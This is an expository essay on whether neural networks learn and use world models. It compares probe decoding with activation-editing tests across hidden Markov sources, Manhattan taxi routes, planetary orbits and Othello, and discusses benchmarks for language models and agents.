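A regression of this kind is called a probe. It shows that someone can work out a variable from the activations, but the network may never use that information. Similarly, a thermostat's casing expands slightly in the heat, so an engineer could work out the temperature by measuring the casing precisely, but the thermostat would work just as well in a casing that didn't expand.

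Ordinary regression is especially likely to pick up such by-products. In Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, the weight that a probe gives to a direction of variation in the activations is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty).

An ordinary probe has no penalty on large weights, so it can give a large weight to a direction that hardly varies. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01.

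To find out whether the network uses a variable, researchers change the activations and check whether its predictions change as they should. Emneby and colleagues did this with the original Mess3 network. They edited its activations so that the probe would read a different posterior, then compared the network's next prediction with the correct one for that posterior:

| How the researchers found the directions to edit | Decoding error | Error after editing |
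|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for edits that work | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the posterior best, but edits based on it had almost no effect. It also decoded best on inputs it hadn't seen, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem. The probe with a penalty gave a visibly distorted fractal, but edits based on it mostly worked. These results support a weaker version of the original conclusion. The network uses information about the posterior, but less precisely than the almost perfect fit suggested. And because Mess3 doesn't separate the posterior from the next prediction, we can't tell from these edits which of them the network uses. RRXOR would provide a stronger test, but Emneby and colleagues didn't include it.

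Such tests also require knowing exactly what the network should predict. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that a researcher can easily get this wrong by one time step. If an edit puts Mess3 in state A just before that state emits a token, the network should predict token A with a probability of 85 per cent, but if the state may change first, the probability should be 77 per cent.

### Language models and unfamiliar sources

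*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on six openly available language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without further training, each model was given 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model. The test used 40 such sources, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

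After that, probes recovered the posterior with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. For two of the four families of sources, the probes were more accurate than any calculation of the posterior from the correct next-token probabilities could be. The researchers then altered the activations at the last ten positions to match a different posterior. They chose the edits by reversing the regression to predict activations from posteriors, which avoids giving large weights to directions that hardly vary. In the later layers, the edits moved the model's prediction towards the one that the new posterior implied, while inserting a random posterior didn't.

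Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict almost optimally, so their evidence has the same form as a selection theorem, in that the posterior is present where prediction is good. "Almost optimally" is generous, though, because for a typical source, a simple predictor that used only the last three to five letters would have matched Qwen3.5-9B's output. The activations contained more information than the models used in their output. The other conditions were largely absent, since the models could look back at every letter and had thousands of activations per layer to represent a handful of probabilities.

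It is also unclear whether the models use the parts of the posterior that don't affect the next letter. When the researchers changed only those parts, they could still detect the change in later layers, but they couldn't establish whether it affected predictions of later letters.

### A street map that seemed to be missing

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks. Almost all the turns the networks rated most likely were legal, and 97 per cent of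 the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has a map. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after routes that reach different situations. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

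| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. To draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, the researchers had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

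Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. From its activations, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times in ten. To test whether the network used this information, they "teleported" the taxi by replacing the activation pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network's next turn was right for the new position. It was never right without the edit, and it was right 8 per cent of the time when they used the pattern for a random intersection.

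Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures to the network losing track of the current intersection. The patterns for different intersections overlap because thousands of them share a small part of the activations. On long routes far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The network then produces a turn that would be legal at another intersection. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of routes completed despite detours from 63 to 72 per cent.

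The behavioural results for the random-walk network still hold, but they don't show that it lacks a map. The conclusion that the other two networks lack one still looks right. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in the one trained with altered distances, although both networks represented the direction of the destination. This is roughly what we would expect from Wentworth's condition about varied tasks, since a random walk can take any street, while shortest routes use a much narrower range of turns. But the random-walk network also had far more training data, about 91 million routes against 2.9 million for shortest routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

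### Kepler without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further on a small number of correct forces, but it predicted other forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. When they gave a comparison model the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the search found the correct law every time.

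Part of the explanation lies in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could see:

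| Past positions visible | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given a long history of the planet's positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, but when given only two positions, it calculates something close to Newton's force. The long history also gave more accurate predictions. The original task did not require Newton's law, because an ellipse is enough to predict the path of a planet around a single sun. The general law would be more useful to a network that had to predict many different kinds of motion.

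The 2025 result therefore holds for the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, but it doesn't establish a limit on transformers in general. Liu and colleagues' positive result is also provisional. They relied on linear probes and didn't edit the network, so they haven't shown that it uses the force to make its predictions.

Vafa and colleagues also suggested that such networks instead learn to group together situations with the same legal moves. They trained networks on Othello, then trained them further to report the position on the board. The reported board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. But that network could also distinguish the intersections, so grouping doesn't rule out a detailed map. Grouping even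 helps, because if the network confuses two such intersections, the turn it chooses is still legal.

### Language models and agents at large

Tests of general-purpose language models have mostly been behavioural. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given but scored only 0.21 on the compression test. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes 43 small grid worlds that a person or a program can explore before answering varied questions about them. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading models. This test comes closer to meeting the condition of varied tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since both studies, however, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.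 As with the taxi network, a poor score also can't show whether a system lacks a world model or has one but uses it unreliably.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of having a world model. In the weak sense, someone can decode the state of the world from the network's activations; the strong sense requires a coherent model. The paper finds mostly the weak kind in language models, and argues that a model recovers the world's structure only as far as its data require. In its example, again from Othello, a network trained on random games passed the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games failed.

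It also points out that an agent can store a map, notes or a simulation program outside the network and consult them. Part of the memory in Wentworth's theorem would then be outside the network, and a probe of the activations would miss it. Researchers could read such a file directly, but to find out whether the agent uses it, they would still have to change an entry and see whether the agent acts differently.
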